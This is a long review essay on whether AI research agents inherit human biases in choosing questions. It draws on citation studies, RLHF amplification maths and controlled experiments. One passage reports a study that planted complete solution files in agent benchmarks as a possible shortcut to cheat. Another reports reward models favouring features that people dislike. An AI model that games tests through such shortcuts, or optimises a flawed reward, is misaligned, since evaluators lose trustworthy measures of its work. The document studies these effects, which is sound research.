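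Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, addressed part of this problem by comparing what scientists did with what they could have done. They again treated research problems as links in a network. They measured a chemical's importance by how many links it had, and a problem's difficulty by how far apart its two chemicals were in the network. They then worked as follows:

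1. They built a model of a scientist who chooses the next link to test according to importance and difficulty.
2. They adjusted the model's preferences until its choices resembled those in 30 years of papers and patents.
3. They ran thousands of other preferences on a sample of the network, using a supercomputer, to see which ones uncovered it with the fewest experiments.

The preferences that matched real scientists' choices favoured links close to important, well-studied molecules, increasingly so over time. This worked well at the start, when almost any experiment near a central molecule was likely to find something, but badly in mature fields, where the best strategies involved more risk and more distant links. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery substantially by keeping others from repeating them.

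Rzhetsky and colleagues measure value by how fast scientists uncover the network, so a link that leads to a treatment and a link that nobody ever uses both count as discoveries. This is closer to information gain than to the value of information. They could also search for good strategies on a network that had already been mapped, which the scientists mapping it couldn't do, so the exact size of the improvement probably wouldn't carry over to real research. The change over time is more believable because it has a simple explanation: the easy links near a central molecule run out.

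Drug development shows a similar concentration. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) simulated how developers choose which proteins their drugs should act on. When the simulated developers preferred proteins that others had already tried, they chose 1,121 proteins, and 175 drugs targeted one protein. When they instead searched through the network of interactions between proteins, they chose 4,055, with at most 10 drugs for any one protein. The journal version adds that the simulation couldn't reproduce the real pattern without the preference for proteins already tried.

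Counting the proteins makes sense only if breadth is good. Many drugs may target the same protein because such drugs help patients, and later ones may be safer than the first. A better measure would be how much patients gained from each strategy, but that is much harder to simulate.

### What citation counts measure

Foster and colleagues also asked whether taking risks paid off, using citations as the reward. Papers with only known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link between known chemicals 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. But these averages leave out projects that never produced a paper. If *p* is the chance that a project succeeds and *C* is the average number of citations when it does, the expected reward is *pC*. A new link is then worth trying for the citations only if

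$$p_{\text{new}} \ge \frac{8.38}{11.00}\,p_{\text{repeat}} \approx 0.76\,p_{\text{repeat}}$$

The figure for a new chemical is 0.65. If 80% of safe projects succeeded, for example, 61% of projects on new links and 52% of projects on new chemicals would have to succeed to match them. Foster and colleagues think risky projects fail more often than this, and that a scientist who wants citations should therefore choose safe ones. They couldn't check the failure rates because their data didn't include failed projects.

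They suggest that scientists who take risks anyway are hoping for a bigger reward. Consistent with this, the work of people who had won any of 137 prizes contained more new chemicals and new links. But prizes go to people whose risks succeeded, so this finding doesn't show whether a young scientist should take them.

Citation counts are a convenient but poor measure of value for this purpose. They depend partly on how many people work on a topic. A paper that stops ten laboratories from wasting a year on a dead end may get few citations, because nobody then writes about the dead end. A result that doctors use every day may also get few, since most doctors don't write papers.

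If people are drawn to findings that overturn an assumption, as Davis argued, they may also cite those findings more. The higher average citation counts for new links and new chemicals could then reflect how interesting the papers were as well as how much they contributed. That would make citations a poor way to test whether scientists choose interesting questions over valuable ones, because citations would partly measure interest.

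### When concentration pays

A field may be using its effort well when it concentrates on a few subjects. Biologists who study a well-known gene can buy antibodies that detect its protein, order mice that lack the gene and compare their results with thousands of others. Someone who studies an obscure gene may have to make the tools first.

Suppose a laboratory can run one experiment a month. An experiment on a famous gene is worth 2 points and one on a neglected gene is worth 3, but the laboratory must first spend six months making tools for the neglected gene. In one year, it gets 12 × 2 = 24 points from the famous gene or 6 × 3 = 18 from the neglected one. In two years, it gets 48 or 54. The neglected gene becomes the better choice after 18 months, or sooner if other laboratories can use the tools.

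So a scientist with a one-year contract may be right to choose the famous gene even though science as a whole would gain more from the neglected one. Effort is then misallocated even though nobody has misjudged the options or followed their curiosity too far. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, who worked on both network studies, proposes changing the incentives. Funders could reward groups, or support individual scientists rather than projects, so that each scientist could spread risk over several projects.

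The example also assumes that experiments on the famous gene keep a value of 2. In a mature field, their value probably falls as researchers answer the obvious questions, which is roughly what happened in the simulations of Rzhetsky and colleagues.

### Four possible causes

Scientists may concentrate on a few subjects because those subjects interest them, are easier to measure, or offer better funding and career prospects, or because other scientists already study them. Interest corresponds to what laboratory work on curiosity studies, but of the four causes it has the least evidence that directly supports it here.

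Ease of measurement probably explains a lot about which genes biologists studied first, but less about why they still study them. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of genes had never had a full paper of their own, although 83% of these already had data that biologists could use to plan an experiment. The biologists whose papers Richardson and colleagues examined had even measured the neglected genes before leaving them out of their abstracts. Follow-up work on those genes may still have been harder. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether an abstract named a gene was whether a large repository stocked a plasmid for it, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene. But laboratories tend to make plasmids for genes they already study, so the availability of a plasmid could be a result of attention as much as a cause.

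Funding tends to go to the same genes. Stoeger and colleagues could predict how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on research into each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. Publications from the agency's exploratory research grants were as concentrated as the rest of the literature, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications.

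Fear that their work will be ignored is a less convincing reason for scientists to avoid neglected genes. Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations, though they found no significant difference for genome-wide experiments. Scientists may not know this, or they may worry more that a project will produce no paper.

It is hard to tell whether researchers choose a popular gene because others study it, or because it has better tools, more background knowledge and more funding. Richardson and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help, in which papers on genome-wide studies would name randomly chosen genes in their abstracts. If later researchers studied the named genes more often than the others, the difference would have to come from the mention.

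None of these studies measured how interesting scientists found their questions. *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery* lists investigators' interests, along with technology, funding and laboratory resources, among the things that affect which experiments they choose. Richardson and colleagues list two psychological explanations that they had no data to test: authors like to start a paper with something familiar, and people fall back on simple rules when they are uncertain. The laboratory findings are also inconclusive, since a taste for novelty should draw people toward unknown genes, but people won't notice a gap in their knowledge of a gene they have never heard of. Concentration on famous genes is therefore weak evidence that scientists have the biases found in curiosity experiments.

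Whatever the cause, a language model trained on these papers gets far more text about the famous genes. The cause is hard to tell from the text, because a paper's introduction is more likely to explain why a gene matters than to mention that the laboratory already had the antibody. An agent that analyses public data doesn't need an antibody or a permanent job, so it could copy a choice that made sense only for the biologist. If its training text was mainly titles and abstracts, that text would also have named only 161 of the 18,295 genes as results of those 148 studies.

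## Why training might pass these biases on, and why it might not

A language model could pick up human taste in questions from the text it learns from, from the people who rate its answers, or from systems that score research ideas. An agent could also pick it up from a search engine while it works. These sources wouldn't all bias an agent in the same direction, and some would produce biases that people don't have.

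### Text about what people found interesting

People write about what interests them and their readers, so the amount of text on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes with the coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths in 2023 and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people that year.

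Developers select from this text, and popularity can affect what they keep. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web pages linked from the forum site Reddit (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). They kept links with a score of at least 3 from users' votes, as a sign that people found them "interesting, educational, or just funny".

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a less direct use of votes. Its developers trained a program to recognise high-quality text, partly on questions from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five forum paired with their top-voted answers. They then used the program to score web pages and kept the highest-scoring ones. The program may mostly have learned to recognise clear explanations, so a page could score well without being interesting.

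Selecting training data can also correct an imbalance between topics. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with public training data, sorted web pages into 24 topics and set each topic's share of the training text separately. Within each topic, it dropped the 40% of pages with the lowest quality scores and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Topic shares in training therefore don't have to match those on the web, although a broad topic such as health could still contain too much about rare, dramatic causes of death.

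Scientific text also has gaps. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that journals favour positive results and ideas that fit current theory. Their main example is the search for solid materials to carry charge in batteries. Several laboratories may have tried a material and dropped it without publishing, so an agent could propose it again. That poor choice of question would come from missing information rather than from a preference for interesting questions.

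Seeing a topic often in training text also doesn't necessarily make a model prefer to investigate it. Some web pages overreport homicide, while others list heart disease as the leading cause of death. A model can learn from both, and its instructions may determine which one influences its choice of question.

### Raters who favour familiar answers

People who rate a model's answers might reward the ones that interest them, but the best evidence is about a different preference, for familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers matched by prompt and human correctness rating. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. Pretrained models give high probabilities to conventional text, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters favour what is familiar.

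If Davis was right that people find a theory interesting when it denies something they assumed, a preference for conventional text could make an agent's questions duller than a curious person's. But the people in this dataset rated answers, and nobody knows how much their preference would affect a model's choice of questions.

Reward models can also learn something that raters didn't want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers correlated on average at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with those of people. The models had learned from human choices to favour features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Like the preference for Tenits in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, this bias wouldn't count as inherited.

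### Past attention as a reward

Some developers now train models directly on what scientists paid attention to. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did this in two steps:

1. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts and earned a reward when it picked the more cited paper.
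2. A second model, Scientific Thinker, read a paper and wrote several ideas for follow-up work. Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

The training thus used citations to old papers to reward untested ideas. For 81.5% of papers, a panel of three other language models preferred the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas to those the same model produced before this training. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows that they appealed to LLM judges, not that they were useful.

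Scientific Judge's accuracy also improved on pairs of papers with closely matched topics, so it learned more than which topics are popular. But training on citations also made it better at predicting which papers got more attention online, with the larger version's accuracy rising from 78.1% to 86.3%. Good papers may attract both citations and attention, but the result is also consistent with citations partly measuring interest.

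In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of evidence, training a reward model on 19,670 pairs of ideas with preferences from peer reviews, citations and automated methods, including LLM judges. They also found that Scientific Judge picked the idea from the accepted paper over the one from the rejected paper only 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Tong and colleagues had reported up to 88.5% on pairs with different review scores. Xin and colleagues' test may have been harder, since they reduced each paper to a short proposal and the paired papers' average review scores could differ by only half a point.

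Developers know that citations are an imperfect reward. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains an AI reviewer to predict them, calls them a noisy proxy for scientific value but the only objective signal available at scale. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) combines citations with an LLM judge, which compares a new idea with the one in a published paper. A favourable verdict counts for more if the published paper has more citations. A model optimising this score would gain most from good ideas on problems that are already famous.

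### Search results and the choice among them

An agent with no preference for famous work could still read mostly famous papers. According to *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023), most search and recommendation systems order their results partly by citation counts. An agent that looks for gaps in the first twenty results will find gaps related to well-known work.

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises evidence that language models favour recent and highly cited papers from prestigious journals and conferences when they write reference lists. Biases by gender, ethnicity and country are weaker in these lists than in human citations, so models don't seem to copy every human bias equally.

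To remove the influence of search, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite at most ten. They hid the citation counts and used invented author names. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured mostly the same papers.

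Eight experts who chose from some of the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them did most of the choosing, so this is limited evidence about experts in general. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models had absorbed scientists' past citation habits, which would be inheritance, or had come to share a view of how a citable paper reads, which would not.

### How copying becomes amplification

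Suppose that people give three topics 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of their attention. An agent that copied them would choose the topics in the same proportions. If training instead squares the shares and rescales them to add up to 1, the largest becomes

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2}=\frac{0.25}{0.38}\approx 0.66$$

and the others become about 0.24 and 0.11. If the next model learned from this model's output and training squared the shares again, they would be about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of any model.

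Training can amplify a preference for certain topics if the people who wrote the training text and the people who rated the model's responses share it. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a response's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning multiplied by the probability the reward model gives it. If writers and raters both favour three topics in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the multiplication squares those shares. If raters have no preference among the topics, the writers' shares stay the same.

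Zhang and colleagues derive a more general version for raters who favour typical text:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π is the probability of response *y* before or after tuning, *α* is how strongly raters favour typical text, and *β* is how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. The last factor depends on *r*, the response's real quality. When *α* equals *β*, the formula squares the original probabilities. When *β* is half of *α*, it cubes them, and the three shares become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A much better response can still become the most likely, so amplification matters most when the options look equally good, as research questions often do.

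However, the formula applies to whole responses, and many responses can share a topic. Suppose the most popular topic's probability of 0.5 is spread evenly over 50 responses, while the least popular topic's 0.2 belongs to a single response. Squaring gives the most popular topic 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 and the least popular topic 0.2² = 0.04, so the least popular topic now has the larger share. The simple example therefore works only if each topic's probability is spread over responses in a similar way.

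Stages of training that don't use human raters can also narrow a model's choices. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of Olmo 3 through training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One version lost 62% of its original diversity when it was trained on worked solutions written by two other models, and only another 4% in preference tuning. A version trained on more varied sources lost 38% at that first stage and another 23% in preference tuning. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

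Some of that loss was useful, because training removed wrong answers. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the people they are supposed to match.

### Why a model might not acquire the bias

A model can predict what people find interesting without favoring it when choosing what to investigate. Before any training on citations, the larger of Tong and colleagues' main models picked the paper with more online attention in 78.1% of pairs. An agent could use such predictions to choose popular questions or to look for ones people have overlooked.

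The answers a model chooses can also differ from the range it describes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas. When asked instead for several states with probabilities, the models gave answers that were, on average, close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. So asking an agent which questions it finds interesting is a weak test of which ones it will pursue.

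A model may also lack the feeling of deprivation that, in Loewenstein's account, drives human curiosity. It could imitate what curious people write without sharing that motive. If so, it should mainly copy habits that show up in text, such as writing about famous genes or praising surprising theories. It should be less likely to copy people's willingness to wait 20 seconds for the answer to a trivia question, which shows up in text far less.

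Training on checkable results could reward useful inquiry directly, but only if it also penalizes useless inquiry. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving a problem and loses 0.02 for each search. A search that raises its chance of success from 60% to 70% increases its expected reward by 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, while a search that can't affect the answer reduces it by 0.02. The agent then learns something close to the value of information. Without the penalty for searching, training wouldn't discourage the useless search.

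Even with a penalty, this training teaches an agent how to investigate a problem that someone else chose, but may not teach it which problem to choose.

### Whether agents can be curious at all

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents explore at random and are not curious, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Asking the model for many ideas, or giving it more documents, changes its output but not its weights. Under the paper's definition, an agent is curious only if it meets the first four conditions in the table, and also the fifth when nobody gives it a question.

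| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions using what it observes during the task | Check that its errors fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for what they will teach it | See whether it picks the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops when researchers remove its reward for learning |
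| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context, the text it is working from | Clear the context but keep its stored memory, then clear both |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

Their example is an agent that studies a new material. An agent that explores at random generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, updates its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

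A model can still learn while its weights stay fixed, just as a statistician can apply the same rule to every dataset and make better predictions as data comes in. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model that uses new observations in its context may meet the first two conditions. Their case then depends on whether the model acts in order to learn and whether it retains the improvement.

Retention matters for a long research project, but it is a strange requirement for curiosity. A person with amnesia can badly want to know what is in a box and forget the answer an hour later. Acting in order to learn is more important, and experiments can test whether an agent does it. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a model, curiosity is undemonstrated rather than absent. This is weaker than their main claim that current agents aren't curious.

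If they are right, agents are more likely to inherit human biases. An agent that doesn't work out what it would learn from a question has to choose in some other way, and an obvious possibility is that it follows patterns in its training text.

Meeting the conditions wouldn't guarantee good choices either, because they concern information, not its value. AutoDiscovery, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues consider close to curious, rewards hypotheses when experimental results change a language model's belief in them. This reward could favour a surprising fact that affects no decision over a small but useful correction.

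### The attraction of measurable problems

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI pulls research toward problems with plenty of data and a number to optimise. They call this the McNamara fallacy: measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. In battery research, an AI system can search for materials that conduct ions well. But a material that does might still fail because it reacts with neighbouring parts or costs too much to manufacture. People still decide which of these problems the system works on.

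Bisht and colleagues rely mainly on Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%. The analysis covers people who chose problems while using AI tools, not agents that choose their own. Bisht and colleagues themselves say that people select the problem before the agent starts.

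An agent trained on thousands of problems with checkable answers might look for such problems when it is free to choose. But a question with a ready dataset takes less work to answer, so a preference for data-rich questions can be sensible. A fair test would offer the agent two questions with the same stated value and required effort, and check whether it still favoured the one with a score to optimise.

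If an agent favoured questions whose answers are easy to measure, the cause would be unclear. It could have learned the preference from the papers of human scientists, who seem to share it, or from its own training on checkable tasks.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that preference tuning pushes models toward the same ideas. When they took ten hypotheses about a materials paper from ten models instead of one, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 2.9 to 3.6. They didn't compare the models with scientists, so the test can't show whether people's ideas would have been more varied.

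### Three rival predictions

Agents might copy the human bias, amplify it or show a different one. Suppose people and agents divide their effort within pairs of equally valuable questions, one more interesting than the other, and people spend 60% of their effort on the more interesting ones. An agent that ignored interest would spend 50% of its effort on them on average.

| Prediction | Result that would favour it | Result from changing the training |
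|---|---|---|
| Agents copy the bias | They also spend about 60% on the interesting questions | The figure falls toward 50% when developers remove the human preference from the training data |
| Agents amplify it | They spend clearly more than 60%, such as 80% | The figure rises above 60% at a particular stage of training, and falls if the human preference is removed |
| Agents have a different bias | They favour the dull questions, or respond to something people ignore, such as whether a program can score the answer | The bias remains after developers remove the human preference |

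The middle prediction is easy to confirm by mistake. If 60% of people always choose the interesting question and the rest never do, an agent that copies the typical person will choose it every time. This would look like amplification compared with the 60% average, but it would match most individuals exactly. Researchers therefore need to compare one model's repeated choices with one person's, as well as with the average.

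More than one prediction could be right, because an agent may share a human bias about one feature of a question but not another. For example, it could favour famous genes because they appear more often in its training text, ignore the suspense of a lottery, and prefer problems with a numerical score because it trained on many of them.

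## Controlled experiments on how agents seek information

The clearest comparisons between agents and people come from tasks where researchers can calculate the best inquiry, or where people have faced the same choices. In most of these experiments, someone else sets the question the agent investigates, so the results show more about how agents choose tests than how they choose topics.

### Which objects switch on a machine

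Psychologists call the machine game that GX-Chen and colleagues used the blicket test, after a made-up word for the objects that can switch the machine on. The text version works as follows:

1. The agent reads that it is in a room with a machine and four or eight objects. Two of the objects are blickets.
2. At each of up to 32 steps, it puts one object on the machine or takes one off, then reads whether the light is on. It can stop early.
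3. It then answers whether each object is a blicket. An attempt counts as correct only if every answer is right.

With eight objects, any combination could be blickets and the rule could be OR or AND, so there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses. Nine tests that each ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses would be enough to find the correct one.

An agent that expects an OR rule may choose poor tests, such as putting each object on the machine alone. This finds every blicket under an OR rule, but under an AND rule with two blickets, the light would never come on, leaving all 28 pairs possible. The agent would do better to put all eight objects on the machine and remove them one at a time, putting back any whose removal turns the light off.

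The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under AND rules than under OR rules. Agents that gathered more information tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some models at times explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models the observations collected by the program that maximises information gain. Every model then answered better under the AND rule, so poor exploration had caused some of the mistakes. But most models still made errors, so they were also drawing wrong conclusions from this ideal evidence.

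The study used a three-object version to compare the models' exploration with children's. Children explored about as much under either rule, while the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the OR rule. Perhaps the models stopped because the results matched what they already expected. Adults might do the same, but the study didn't cover their exploration.

Their proposed correction makes the model's starting assumptions explicit. The model writes many possible rules as short programs, such as one in which the light is on when object 1 or object 2 is on the machine. The system discards duplicates and gives the remaining rules equal weight. The model then chooses actions to eliminate as many rules as possible, and the system deletes each rule that the results contradict. When agents started with enough rules (the experiment used up to 96), they did as well under AND as under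 OR.

This suggests that the models could reason about AND rules but initially gave them too little weight. The correction still depends on the model writing down the true rule at some point, which is much easier in a game with two kinds of rule than in a real laboratory.

### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Wason's number game offers a second comparison with people. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to eight models, three of which played both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering). Each of these eleven set-ups played 80 games of up to 45 turns. The researchers calculated the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that fitted it.

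In Wason's experiment, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so they tested more like the second group. The comparison is loose, because Wason used a single rule and the models had to state a guess before every test.

Set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but testing against a guess wasn't the only thing that mattered. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to try an example opposite to the last in some respect, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. In the six set-ups with reasoning, these raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. This doesn't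 show that the bias has the same cause in models and people, since trying opposites would help almost any player when the hidden rules are broad.

Newer models show less of this habit. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in Wason's game with categories and tested twelve models on 100 games. A player might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". As in the original game, the first guess is usually too narrow.

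Models without reasoning chose tests that fitted their current guess 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them solved 41% of the games. GPT-5.2-Chat chose such tests only 27% of the time and solved 75%. Wason's ratios correspond to roughly 81% for the people who were wrong at first and 36% for those who were right. In their choice of tests, the models without reasoning therefore resembled the people who were wrong at first, and the strongest reasoning models resembled those who were right.

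If the habit came from human text, later training can apparently remove much of it. But the reasoning models differed from the others in ways besides reasoning, and no people played this version. Each model also judged its own tests, although Bertolazzi and colleagues found that errors in judging had little effect on success.

### Retelling stories

Some of the early evidence for human-like tastes in language models came from a version of the telephone game. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to summarize a story, then to summarize its own summary, for three rounds in total. The stories came from five experiments in which people had passed them on. Like those people, the model tended to keep details that were negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes.

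The largest effect was for warnings in a product report, such as a claim that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles. The model kept warnings about 52 percentage points more often than other statements. For details that fitted gender stereotypes, the difference was about 6 points. Keeping the warnings may have been good judgement, since the report was meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoe. The model also favoured gossip over other social information, but people in the original experiment did not.

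Later results are mixed. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites a study of model chains that found a strong preference for factual information, unlike the human pattern. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 rounds of Gemini 3.0 Flash and found that emotion faded, especially morally charged negative emotion. The texts and instructions differed from those in the 2023 study, so this was not a strict replication, and nobody seems to have published one. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about current models. It also concerns what a model keeps from a text, while an agent's choice of question depends on what it looks for.

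The details a model keeps could still affect later questions if agents pass summaries to one another. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, only 8.8 of a news article's 26 marked details remained on average, and evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared faster than names. An agent that read only the final version would see fewer signs of what was still uncertain.

### Finding hidden ships

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and 42 people played a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the captain, tries to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The captain has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board.

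To calculate a question's expected information gain, a program generates many boards that fit what the captain knows. It translates the question into code and runs the code on each board. Let *p* be the chance of a "yes" across these boards, and *ε* the chance that the partner answers wrongly. Then

$$\text{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where *H*ᵦ is the entropy of an event with two outcomes. The first term is how uncertain the captain is about which answer will come back, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from possible mistakes. With *ε* at 0.1, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.531 bits, the most possible. One with a 10% chance of a "yes" gains about 0.21 bits, and one whose answer the captain already knows gains nothing.

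People's questions averaged 0.351 bits of information, which was useful but well below the maximum. About 18.5% of questions from Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o gained no information. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions and used about 8 questions per game, while the two weaker models used 14 or 15. Asking redundant questions is therefore unlikely to be an inherited bias, at least in this game.

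Grand and colleagues then added three strategies based on Bayesian probability:

- To choose a question, the model proposes several, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- To choose a shot, the program picks the square most likely to contain a ship, given the possible boards.
- To choose between asking and shooting, the program estimates the best chance of a hit after an answer. The captain asks if 0.95 times this chance is higher than the best chance of a hit now.

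The first strategy nearly eliminated redundant questions but raised the two weaker models' scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships and penalises wasted shots. All three strategies together raised Llama-4-Scout from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o from 0.450 to 0.782, while GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help. In comparisons on the same boards, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%.

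The weaker models apparently couldn't turn better information into better shots. Even an excellent question may be worth little to an agent that can't use the answer to find the best action. The third strategy comes closer to the value of information than the first, because it compares chances of a hit rather than bits of information.

The method also improved play in the guessing game *Guess Who?* Both games have a known set of possibilities that a program can simulate, which most research questions lack.

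### Choosing what to learn

The experiment closest to choosing one's own research topic is an alchemy game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, each run about 50 times. In every round, the player chose one of six potions to make and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a particular order. Some recipes gave clues to others. After 144 rounds of free choice, the players took a surprise test on all the potions. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

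People chose a two-ingredient potion in 61% of rounds and repeated their previous choice in 54%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easier potions more often than people did, and most models repeated their previous choice more often. During the free rounds, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B largely kept making potions they already knew how to make. They made potions correctly more often than people in those rounds, but their scores fell sharply in the test.

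Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, and it was nearly perfect on the potions it had practised, but its choices were less varied than people's. Runs of the same model also differed from each other less than people did. People showed no preference based on the order of the list, but most models favoured whichever potion came first. GPT-5 didn't, and Qwen3 32B preferred later ones.

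Asking models to reason step by step or to act like the human participants made little difference overall. The conclusions also held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as people, so the differences probably don't come from presenting the game as text.

These results are evidence against the models simply copying people, but they don't show that the models chose badly. Players could make a familiar potion to collect successes or try different ones to learn, and nobody told them which mattered. The models' preference for sure successes might come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

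### Ignoring an answer in plain sight

People will often pay for an answer they can't use, while agents may not look at an answer that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks used to test agents. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where they do everyday jobs such as managing email, the help page listed a command that would return the solution.

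The table shows the share of all runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's input, and the share in which the agent opened the file or called the command. The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

| Tasks | Solution appeared | Agent used or examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
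| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The Terminal-Bench gap is smaller among runs where the solution appeared. In those runs, gpt-oss-120b examined the solution 46% of the time and the Cohere model about 63%. The AppWorld result is harder to explain. There, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs but called it in 0.5%.

Following a planted solution guaranteed success, while gpt-oss-120b completed only 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without one. Engländer and colleagues had an LLM judge check the reasoning in runs where agents saw the solution but left it alone. The judge found no case of an agent avoiding the solution because it suspected a trap or a way to cheat, and usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. Agents can have reasons that they don't write down, but increasing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning raised the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it examined the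 solution from 18% to 46%, counting only runs where the solution appeared.

Adding a file-editing tool also helped agents complete more tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, but made them less likely to examine a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on learned ways of using the tool instead of looking around. They attribute the wider problem to training on example runs that rarely contain surprises, from which models learn to look for particular information and ignore the rest.

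This bias would come from training, but there is little reason to call it inherited from humans. No people did these tasks. Busy programmers might also miss an unexpected file, but they seem less likely to read that a command returns the complete solution and then almost never try it.

### Curious questions in conversation

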